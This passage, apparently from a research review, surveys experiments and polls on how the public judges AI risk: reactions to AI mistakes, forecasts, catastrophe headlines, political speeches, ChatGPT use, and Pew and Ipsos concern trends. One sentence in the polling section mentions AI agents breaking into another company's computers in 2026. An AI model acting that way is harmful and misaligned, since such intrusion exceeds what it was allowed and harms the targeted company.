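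Meikle expected the sixth study to show motivated reasoning and exponential growth bias reinforcing each other, so that people would resist bad news most when growth was fast, but he did not find this. Another result counts somewhat against the trajectory account. Meikle showed each participant one calculated date for when AI would reach essentially all jobs: 4516 at a constant 50,000 jobs a year, 2101 at 10% annual growth, or 2055 at 50%. Average agreement was 3.99, 3.76 and 3.63 respectively, so moving the event some 2,460 years closer lowered the average by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants might have reacted more strongly to seeing all three dates, but people in ordinary life also tend to meet forecasts one at a time.

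Meikle and Bonner published this research in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in 2024, in a six-page article titled *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The University of Kansas describes two experiments with several hundred Americans. One found that people resist the unwelcome implications even of growth rates they predicted themselves, which matches the design of the chimpanzee study. The other is harder to place, because the university's sample question is about how positive people feel about a future in which AI equals human intelligence, and none of the six dissertation studies included that question. The article therefore seems to combine the chimpanzee design with newer material.

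Taken at face value, the dissertation studies suggest that slightly fewer people believe a forecast of rapid progress when it also predicts a disaster. The effect is too small to explain why anyone ignores the trend altogether.

### What one answer tells people about the next

Most people probably learn about AI's limits more often from its mistakes than from forecasts. How much they infer about a system from a mistake depends on what they think makes a task hard.

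Teachers know how to do this with students. Suppose a strong student gets 99% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 10%. A teacher who thinks a new student equally likely to be strong or weak, and sees one wrong answer, should update as follows:

odds of strong after the mistake = odds before × (strong student's failure rate / weak student's failure rate)

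A wrong answer to a hard question lowers the chance that the student is strong from 50% to 36%, while a wrong answer to an easy question lowers it to 5%. A correct answer is much more informative when the question is hard.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people judge machines with the same reasoning they use to judge other people, and that this reasoning can be wrong for machines. They call this human projection. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests, and gave samples of the same questions to adults online. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. The adults, by definition, did worse on the harder questions, but ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so a mistake on an easy question revealed no more about its ability than a mistake on a hard one.

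Another 911 people predicted, for money, how ChatGPT would do on particular questions. Their average estimate of 80% was almost exactly right, but they misjudged which questions it would get wrong, expecting about 90% success on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. A separate group of 222 people, who predicted how a random human would do, expected a drop from 85% to 30%. People thus expect questions that are harder for humans to be harder for AI too, but they expect success to fall only about half as steeply for AI as for humans.

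Dreyfuss and Raux next showed each participant one real answer from ChatGPT and asked them to revise their prediction of how it would do on a different, hard question. As with the students, participants lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy question than after one on a hard question, and raised them more after a success on a hard question than after one on an easy question.

Projecting human difficulty onto an AI system gives roughly right predictions when the system's failures follow that difficulty. METR's time horizon is a useful measure only because AI agents fail more often at tasks that take people longer. Dreyfuss and Raux tested a 2023 model on one kind of question, and they present the flat pattern they found as an example of a mismatch between people and machines, not as a general law about AI.

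The type of mistake also affects whether people keep using a system. Dreyfuss and Raux collected real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood the question. Parents had rated the answers as equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. For instance, if a parent asked which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it would be an understandable mistake, and advice on baby food would be a strange one. The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents one type or the other. Strange mistakes reduced trust 75% more than understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so the strange mistakes misled people about its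 quality.

Research on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on a statistical model even when it outperforms people, had already found that mistakes damage trust in machines. In the best-known experiments, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants who had watched a model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. In other studies, however, people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain the conflict, because it makes people expect too much of AI on some tasks and too little on others.

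Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalise from one answer. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 subjects and puzzle types. In each, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, should hardly affect what they expect in arithmetic. In a statistical model fitted to these judgments, the chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

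Because of that difference, people could underestimate what AI has been shown to do, even if they use it every day. As a system gradually gets better at hard tasks, people regard many of its successes as irrelevant to what else it can do, while each remaining mistake is more likely than a success to change their minds.

A model that is usually right can also give people false confidence about the cases in which it is wrong. Vafa and colleagues give examples in which a model answered one question correctly, people raised their expectations for a second, and the model got it wrong. In one, the model worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. They also compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4, the strongest, matched expectations best for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, but worst for a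 user who demands 99% confidence, although the eight scores were very close in that case.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people likewise overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an agent's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence against this.

The same assumption can lead people to treat AI as good at everything or at nothing. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, with feedback after each. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both types of task, while the human succeeded 78% of the time on one and 23% on the other. Even after this feedback, 34% of participants chose the AI for both types when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. In the researchers' theoretical model of a technology that improves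 over time, people who assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI adopt it later than they should, and then use it even for tasks that humans do better.

If beliefs about risk change in the same way, the public could underrate AI for years and then change its mind suddenly, without any jump in capability. In a poll, that shift would look much like a reaction to an event. This is speculation, since these experiments measured expected performance, not fear.

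### Why easy mistakes persist

People may keep underrating AI as long as it fails at things they find easy, and a system can fail at those even after mastering hard tasks, because what is hard or easy for people need not be so for machines. AI researchers have long known this as Moravec's paradox. ChatGPT passed a business-school course in operations management, yet failed to count the letters "r" in "strawberry". Those examples are old by the standards of AI, but Dreyfuss and Raux also cite research from 2024 in which AI agents often struggled with tasks that people find simple and did better on some that people find demanding.

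Even a model that rarely fails at easy questions produces many visible mistakes. If it gets 97% of them right and its mistakes are independent, someone who asks 23 easy questions has about an even chance of seeing at least one mistake. People are probably also more likely to pass on a ridiculous mistake than a correct answer, so even those who rarely see mistakes themselves may hear about many.

A model can become far better at long tasks and still make some mistakes that a child would avoid. METR's time horizon doesn't necessarily reflect such mistakes, because METR mostly uses software tasks to measure it. Someone who judges AI by its silliest mistakes could therefore miss several doublings of the time horizon.

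### Whether mistakes reassure people or worry them

A mistake can make AI seem less dangerous, because it suggests that the system is too weak to do much harm on purpose or in the wrong hands. It can also raise concern by suggesting that the system is unreliable and can therefore do harm wherever people depend on it.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people connect mistakes with harm. In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 960 Americans, each of whom read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Some read only what the user wanted and had to imagine what might go wrong, while others also read about a failure. When people had to imagine the failure, 28% of their answers mentioned poor output and 27% mentioned made-up information. Few mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect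 data.

Participants associated the same type of mistake with very different harms in different scenarios. In one, a chatbot tells a user preparing a trivia night that no African country's name begins with K, overlooking Kenya, and participants thought of false beliefs and loss of trust. In another, the chatbot suggests a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts to a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and participants thought of bodily injury. Li and colleagues class both mistakes as failures of common sense. Participants mostly named the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure, so they seem to have judged the danger much more by what the user was relying on the chatbot for than by the mistake itself.

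These participants saw mistakes as a source of risk. One said they had asked AI for recipes but would not do so for a friend with an allergy, because a mistake "could be life and death". But knowing about mistakes didn't turn people against AI. When participants explained their opinion of AI's capabilities, 55% of the answers were entirely positive, and some who mentioned mistakes still called AI a great tool for anyone who keeps its mistakes in mind. Almost half of the participants wanted governments or regulators to deal with the potential harms, and nearly as many wanted AI companies to do so.

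Non-users mostly had a low opinion of both AI's capabilities and its impact, while users had a high opinion of both. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people worried more about AI simply because they thought it was more capable. The comparison is weak evidence, because only about 60 participants were non-users, and people who dislike AI may avoid it and so never see it work. People can also object to AI's impact for reasons that have little to do with how powerful it is, as one non-user did in saying that developers had built it on stolen work.

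The sample as a whole was also unusually familiar with AI. Among participants, 93% used generative AI and 85% had used ChatGPT, whereas only 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT in a Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite. Most scenarios also asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, which makes people think of unreliability more readily than misuse. A survey that described a criminal or a hostile government using the same chatbot might have found that its mistakes reassured people.

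The experiments on generalisation suggest that an AI's mistakes would reassure people. If a mistake on an easy question makes people think a system is less able, it should also make them less afraid of what it could do in a criminal's hands or outside human control. Li and colleagues observed the worrying effect of mistakes directly, but the reassuring effect remains an inference because none of these studies measured both in the same people. The two effects concern different dangers, so a mistake can reassure someone about one danger and worry them about another.

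The present-level account therefore predicts that improvements in AI could either raise or lower overall concern. People should worry less about relying on a faulty system as AI makes fewer mistakes, but more about a powerful system as AI gains new abilities. A poll that measures only overall concern about AI combines these two fears, so its results could stay flat while both change.

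## Experiments that tell people about AI's future or let them use AI

Researchers have tried to change people's views of AI by giving them forecasts, headlines or speeches about its future, or by letting them use AI, work under it or watch it do their job. Believable forecasts should change how much people worry if they judge risk by where capability is heading, and using or watching AI should do so if they judge it by what systems can do now.

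### Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In the most direct test of forecasts, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that, according to experts, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were about it. They also rated policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

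Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which describes how a sense of distance, including distance in time, affects people's judgments. The theory suggests that a danger two years away should feel more real than one 36 years away, and so cause more concern. But UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally increased neither concern about job loss nor support for any of the policies in the study. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, they found that the forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy preferences.

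When each forecast was compared separately with the control group, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers suggest that participants may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This doesn't mean that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast did. One group can differ significantly from the control group while another narrowly misses significance, even if the two groups hardly differ from each other.

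The experiment could also have missed a small effect of the date. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. A comparison between two of them would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, the size of the smallest effect in Meikle's studies of motivated reasoning.

If the 2060 forecast had a real effect, it is hard to explain by a change in when people expected AI to take jobs. Laypeople in Meikle's study thought human-level AI was as likely as not by 2040. Someone with that view who believed the forecast would expect AI to take jobs later than they had thought, and should have worried less. More likely, the text made some people think about a possibility they had ignored, and the date hardly mattered.

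These results look bad for the trajectory account, but they test it only if the forecasts changed what people expected. The effect of a forecast on worry is roughly

change in worry = change in expected date × worry per year of change

UC Merced reports that the forecasts did not meaningfully change participants' estimates of when job losses would occur, although some predicted automation somewhat sooner. If people's expectations don't change, their worry won't either, even if it depends strongly on those expectations. The experiment is good evidence that a short text giving an early date has little effect, but much weaker evidence about people who do come to expect powerful AI soon.

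*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews earlier experiments on automation that also found limited effects on policy preferences. An experiment by Zhang (2022) changed people's factual beliefs about the risks of automation but not their policy preferences. Another, by Gallego and colleagues (2022), increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating the people who lose out. So even a forecast that people believe might make them want restrictions on AI but not more welfare spending, or might not affect their politics at all.

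### Headlines about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, studied warnings of AI catastrophe. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

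In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability of causing catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, they raised ratings by 0.25 points on that scale and by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. The ten-point result was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested (69 across the three experiments).

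These ratings are harder to interpret because participants rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. A higher rating could mean that the person now thinks AI is more capable, more dangerous, or both. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

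The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI already does. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated it 0.11 points higher.

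Whatever they had read, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Both the present-level account and the trajectory account can explain this. People have seen AI spread misinformation and have not seen it escape human control, but someone who follows the trend closely can also think that misinformation in the next ten years is more likely than extinction. The effect of the catastrophe headlines is more informative, because participants who read them rated the danger higher without learning of any new ability that they could see for themselves. That is hard to explain if only demonstrated capability matters. It fits both the trajectory account and the event-and-cue account, because news headlines are also cues.

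### Political speeches and campaign messages

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested whether political speeches have similar effects on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Some participants read a made-up politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and had to answer questions about it correctly to continue. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised this share by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

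The pessimistic statement had a larger effect on people's reasons. It made participants 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained in their own words why politicians should or should not act. It did not make them feel less secure in their own jobs, and it had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign one.

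About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences in policy preferences between the groups. A sample that large would probably have revealed an effect as big as the original 6.7 points, so most of the effect had disappeared. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American presidential election and the German government had collapsed, which may have made participants forget the paragraph about AI.

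*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages on different subjects in a test with 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, came last in every demographic group, though people can believe a message without being mobilised by it. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation, and they ran the test to find out which messages would help.

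They attribute the weakness of extinction messages partly to exponential growth bias, and also to people avoiding thoughts about death and having nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. A ranking of messages can't show which of these explanations is right. It also doesn't compare present dangers with future ones, because most of the jobs that people fear losing to AI are jobs they still have, so a message about employment is largely a forecast too. It may differ from a message about extinction in that people can easily imagine losing a job.

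### An evening at Harvard

People change their estimates of catastrophe after hearing an hour of argument about it, at least for that evening. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

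Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people giving a higher answer afterwards, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one.

| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
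|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this gradient if people were learning, since newcomers had the most to learn. The fall among experts comes from only two people. But there was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel expected to give one, even in an anonymous survey.

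The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was in the 40% to 60% range, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of them are missing from the comparison. The survey shows that argument moves some interested people, but not how the general public would respond.

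### Effects on one scale

To compare these results, we can divide each change by the length of its scale. A change of 100% would then mean that everyone went from the lowest possible answer to the highest. For yes-or-no questions, the result is the change in percentage points.

| Study and treatment | What people judged | Change as share of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, catastrophe headlines, first experiment | AI's capability of causing catastrophe | +7.0% |
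| Same headlines, third experiment, five-point scale | Same | +6.3% |
| Same headlines, third experiment, ten-point scale | Same | +3.4% (not significant) |
| Same headlines, third experiment, five-point scale | AI's capability of causing present harms | +3.0% (not significant) |
| Battiston and colleagues, pessimistic speech | Whether politicians should intervene | +6.7% |
| Same study, optimistic speech | Same | −2.6% |
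| Kestin and Soares, public event | Probability of catastrophe | +6.4% (no control group) |

Five headlines, a short speech and an hour-long event each changed answers by about 6% or 7%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the questions and audiences differed so much, and newcomers at Harvard changed their answers more than these figures show. None of the treatments made an unworried group worried.

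### Using ChatGPT

If people judge AI by what they can see it do, using it should affect their views more than reading headlines does. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. In a survey that typically took 28 minutes, participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answered questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

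Haslberger and colleagues found that, contrary to their prediction, using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI. Users were more likely than the control group to see AI as good for themselves and for society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. The researchers had also predicted that users would become more afraid for their jobs, but users did not feel at greater risk of losing them to technology or to a more tech-savvy person.

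This counts against the simplest version of the present-level account, in which people worry more as they see AI do more. However, the tasks showed participants that ChatGPT was useful but did not show what it could do if criminals used it or if it were outside human control. Participants also already had ChatGPT accounts, so half an hour of office work may not have taught them much about its abilities.

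Using ChatGPT also made people more supportive of progressive social policies and led them to place themselves further to the political left. The researchers suggest that users expected to benefit from AI but thought others might lose out through no fault of their own. This explanation was not preregistered, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, people can want the government to do more about AI's effects while becoming less worried about AI.

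An American experiment found a more mixed reaction. Noy and Zhang, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Using it cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. It also temporarily increased both their concern and their excitement about AI.

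The tasks may explain the difference. The British participants all did the same general office work, whereas the Americans saw AI do work close to their own jobs. Someone who sees AI write a good email may think of the time they'll save, while someone who sees it write a good press release may think of the people who write press releases for a living. The two experiments can't establish this, because they also differ in many other ways.

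### Working for an algorithm

In 2023, researchers ran a field experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to study how people are affected when AI makes a decision about them. American workers first answered a survey and heard that they might get further work, either cataloguing texts for $1 or rating comments for $3. Three days later, they learned which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of staff had decided. In fact, everyone read eight comments by experts and rated their tone. The comments were mostly about the benefits of AI for some workers, mostly about its harms for others, and about fashion for the rest.

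Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers about using algorithms instead of people for public decisions, such as granting parole, placing police patrols and allocating food stamps. About 1,500 workers completed all three stages. Having an algorithm as a boss had no effect on their answers, even among workers the algorithm had turned down for the better job.

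Almost three-quarters of the workers assigned by the algorithm later remembered this correctly. Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put less effort into the task than those with a human boss, but they didn't carry the experience over to their views on policy. Reading positive comments about AI had a larger effect, raising support for using it in public decisions by 0.043 to 0.045 points on the researchers' scale, while the largest estimate for the algorithmic boss was 0.010. The effect of the comments was still present days later, whereas the effect of the speeches in Battiston and colleagues' study was gone after two months.

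In this experiment, telling people about AI had an effect, but experience with it did not. However, the workers knew only that the algorithm had decided who got which job, an unimpressive task that computers could do long before 2023. The researchers also did not ask how dangerous people thought AI was. Someone can oppose computerised parole decisions because they seem unjust, whatever they think of AI's abilities.

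### Watching AI do the job

Few experiments have shown people an AI system at work and then measured their views. The closest is *What If You See It?* by Anelli, Colantone and colleagues (2025), which showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. They treat the videos as a threat to the viewer's own job, which suggests that support for restrictions rose.

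Of these experiments, this one is the best evidence for the present-level account, because workers changed their minds about policy after seeing a specific ability. It also fits the idea that people react to AI doing their own work. But the videos may also have changed workers' expectations of future AI. A lawyer who sees a model draft a contract may conclude that the next version will do the rest of the job.

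Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch a video summarizing recent evidence on AI's productivity benefits, one summarizing evidence on its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated one. The displacement video had large effects for a survey experiment. It reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI and to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and their staffing intentions by 0.2.

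Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan for another video experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which would survey 1,500 people between 16 and 27 June 2026. One group would watch a video on how technology can replace workers, another a video on how it can make workers more productive, and a control group a video on an unrelated economic theorem. The registry lists no results. None of the videos demonstrates what AI can do, so any results will show the effect of learning some economics.

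Experiments offer even less evidence on reports of harm. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested 491 people's reactions to using generative AI for health advice. Coverage stressing the risks raised perceived risk compared with coverage stressing the benefits, but on average it did not change attitudes or willingness to use the AI. Outside experiments, Trippenbach and colleagues note that web search data showed almost no interest in "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when suicides linked to AI were in the news. This fits the event-and-cue account, though search data measure people's attention rather than their opinions.

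### Were the messages too weak?

A paragraph of text is a weak treatment compared with years of news, conversation and daily use of AI, and many participants in survey experiments evidently take in little of what they read. Battiston and colleagues' effects roughly doubled when they looked only at people who had made few mistakes on the questions about the speech, though those people may differ from the rest in other ways.

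Yet weak treatments can't be the whole explanation, because some short ones worked well. Merritt and colleagues changed managers' plans considerably with a brief video. Battiston and colleagues' treatment, also brief, had an effect of 6.7 points, or about 0.14 standard deviations, which is less than a third of the effect on managers in the same units. The managers answered questions about their own plans, whereas participants in most other experiments answered questions about national policy or the fate of humanity, where their answers had no consequences for them.

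Sample size alone also doesn't explain Menon and Zhang's null result on policy. When they pooled the forecasts, they compared about 1,830 people with 610, which gave them roughly an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. They could easily have missed an effect half that size. The comparison between an early and a late date is less secure because it involved fewer people.

A stronger version of the objection is that repetition matters more than length. People may dismiss one forecast of powerful AI by 2030 but take the idea seriously after hearing it from a colleague, a newspaper and a politician. No experiment here tested this by repeating its message over weeks. The effects that Battiston and colleagues found disappeared, which suggests that a message would at least have to be repeated to have a lasting influence.

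### Did people believe the forecasts?

Disbelief is a better explanation for Menon and Zhang's results. Suppose a woman expects machines to take over her job in 2045 and gives an expert forecast a tenth of the weight in her new estimate. A forecast of 2026 would move her estimate to early 2043, and one of 2060 would move it to mid-2046. The forecasts are 34 years apart, but her estimates would differ by little more than three years. If she also gave less weight to forecasts further from her own, the gap would be even smaller.

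The public is likely to discount forecasts in this way because it expects slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 survey on when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The public's median date was 2037, and the experts' was 2030. People may also discount a forecast because they dislike it, but Meikle's experiments suggest that this motivated reasoning has only a small effect.

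A person who read in March 2024 that AI might replace teachers and nurses by 2026 had good reason to doubt it, even if they expected rapid progress. To test the trajectory account, researchers need to find out whether people who do change their forecast also change how much they worry. They could make forecasts easier to believe, for example by explaining the evidence behind them or naming forecasters with a good record, and then compare the change in each group's expectations with the change in its worry.

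### Were people already as worried as they could be?

On some questions, so many people were already worried that agreement could hardly rise. At the Harvard event, 93% of the matched participants agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. A researcher who recorded only agreement or disagreement would have missed most of this change.

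Battiston and colleagues' experiment left plenty of room for opinions to change. In the control group, 36% did not want politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic speech had an effect equivalent to persuading nearly a fifth of them. The rise in concern about job losses came mostly from readers who had started out optimistic. Those who were already pessimistic had less reason to change their answers, which limited the effect somewhat, but only in that part of the sample.

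*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker puts the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, whether or not they use it at work. That is high for such a short period, but a convincing forecast could raise it much further. The headlines in the Zurich experiments had similar room to raise people's ratings of catastrophe, which were well below their ratings of present harms.

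### Trend against demonstration

None of these experiments directly compares the effects of a trend and a demonstration. The algorithmic boss experiment comes closest, because it randomised both what people experienced and what they read, but the algorithm demonstrated no notable ability and the experts' comments contained no trend line. Comparing separate studies doesn't help much. Menon and Zhang's forecasts didn't change policy preferences while Anelli and colleagues' videos affected them, but the videos were about the viewer's own occupation and the forecasts were about work in general.

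Showing one group a chart and another a video would not be enough to tell whether people judge AI risk by what systems can do now or by where capability is heading. A video of an impressive system changes what people think AI can do now, and probably also what they expect in five years. If the video worried people more than the chart did, either account could explain it.

Researchers could instead show all participants an AI completing the same task, but tell some that AI could already do it three years ago and others that every system failed at it until this spring. The present-level account predicts that both groups will worry equally. The trajectory account predicts more worry in the group told that the ability is new, as long as they conclude that progress is fast, which the researchers would have to ask about. Only one history can be true of a given task, so to avoid deceiving anyone,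 the researchers would need two tasks that viewers find equally impressive, one that AI mastered years ago and one that it has only just learned to do.

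## Whether opinion polls moved with capability, its trend or events

Experiments measure how people react to a text or video, usually within minutes, while opinion polls track the public's views over years. In those years AI became far more capable, and in 2026 AI agents broke into another company's computers. The timing of a change in opinion can count against an explanation for it, though polls can't prove what caused the change. In the United States, concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023 and has hardly moved since, although AI has kept improving.

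### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

The most useful American series is from Pew Research Center (2026), which lists six readings of a question about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The question's wording was different in 2021 but has otherwise stayed the same.

| Interviews | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | New AI since the previous reading |
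|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | ChatGPT, two weeks earlier |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | GPT-4o, which holds spoken conversations |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | o3, with a time horizon of 110 minutes |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours |

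OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pew's interviews two weeks later show almost no change from the year before. Few people had tried it by then. The jump of 14 percentage points came over the next eight months. During that time OpenAI released GPT-4, but there were also public warnings about AI. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. By May 2023, 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll believed that AI could threaten civilization, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

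Concern doesn't depend in any simple way on measured capability. The last four readings differ so little that chance could explain the differences. Yet METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days implies that AI's time horizons grew about 42-fold between the 2023 and 2026 readings, and the faster rate METR found for models since 2023 implies about 270-fold growth. In the 21 months before the 2023 reading, concern rose by 15 points, though the long-run rate implies only about tenfold growth in time horizons.

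The public probably saw AI capability jump in 2023, though METR's trend line has no matching jump. OpenAI had been selling software developers access to similar models for months before ChatGPT, so the release mainly showed a mass audience what language models could already do.

### What the plateau means for the three accounts

If people judge risk by what they can see AI do now, concern should have kept rising after 2023 as AI improved. This account could still be right if most people didn't notice the improvement. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may never find out that newer models can also do a day's worth of programming. It could also be right if falling worry about mistakes cancelled out rising worry about powerful systems. Answers to Pew's question can't confirm either explanation.

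The trajectory account's simpler explanation is that people concluded in 2023 that AI would become powerful, and it then improved about as fast as they expected, so they had no reason to change their answers. It is doubtful that the public's expectations were this accurate, because most people badly underestimate exponential growth. The explanation also conflicts with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), in which a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who judge risk by expected capability should become more worried after a surprise like that.

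The event-and-cue account predicts the jump in concern but not the plateau that followed. If the news and warnings of 2023 raised concern, it should have faded as they did. Continued heavy coverage of AI may have kept it from fading. To test that, researchers would need to compare concern with the amount and tone of coverage over the same years.

The plateau is also less informative than it looks, because Pew's question misses some changes in worry. Someone who becomes both more concerned and more excited may give the same answer as before, and so may someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is terrified now. The question is also about the use of AI in daily life, so respondents may not think about what criminals could do with AI or what AI could do outside human control.

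### The same timing abroad

The timing was similar in other countries. The polling company Ipsos has surveyed people in about 30 countries about AI every year since 2022. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes shifted suddenly between the first two surveys, which Ipsos attributes to ChatGPT, and have changed little since. AI products made 52% of people nervous in 2025, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), and an average of 50% in the 2026 Ipsos survey.

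Levels of concern differ widely between countries. In Britain, 62% of people are nervous about AI products and 29% are excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and that these countries are among the most optimistic about AI. People everywhere can see much the same AI systems improving at the same rate, so neither present capability nor its trend can explain why Britons are more nervous than Malaysians, though either could explain why concern changed over time within a country.

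Like the Swedish survey, the optimism in Southeast Asia shows that people can expect a great deal from AI without fearing it. In Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, an average of 54% across the 32 countries said that AI products had changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected a greater impact in the next three to five.

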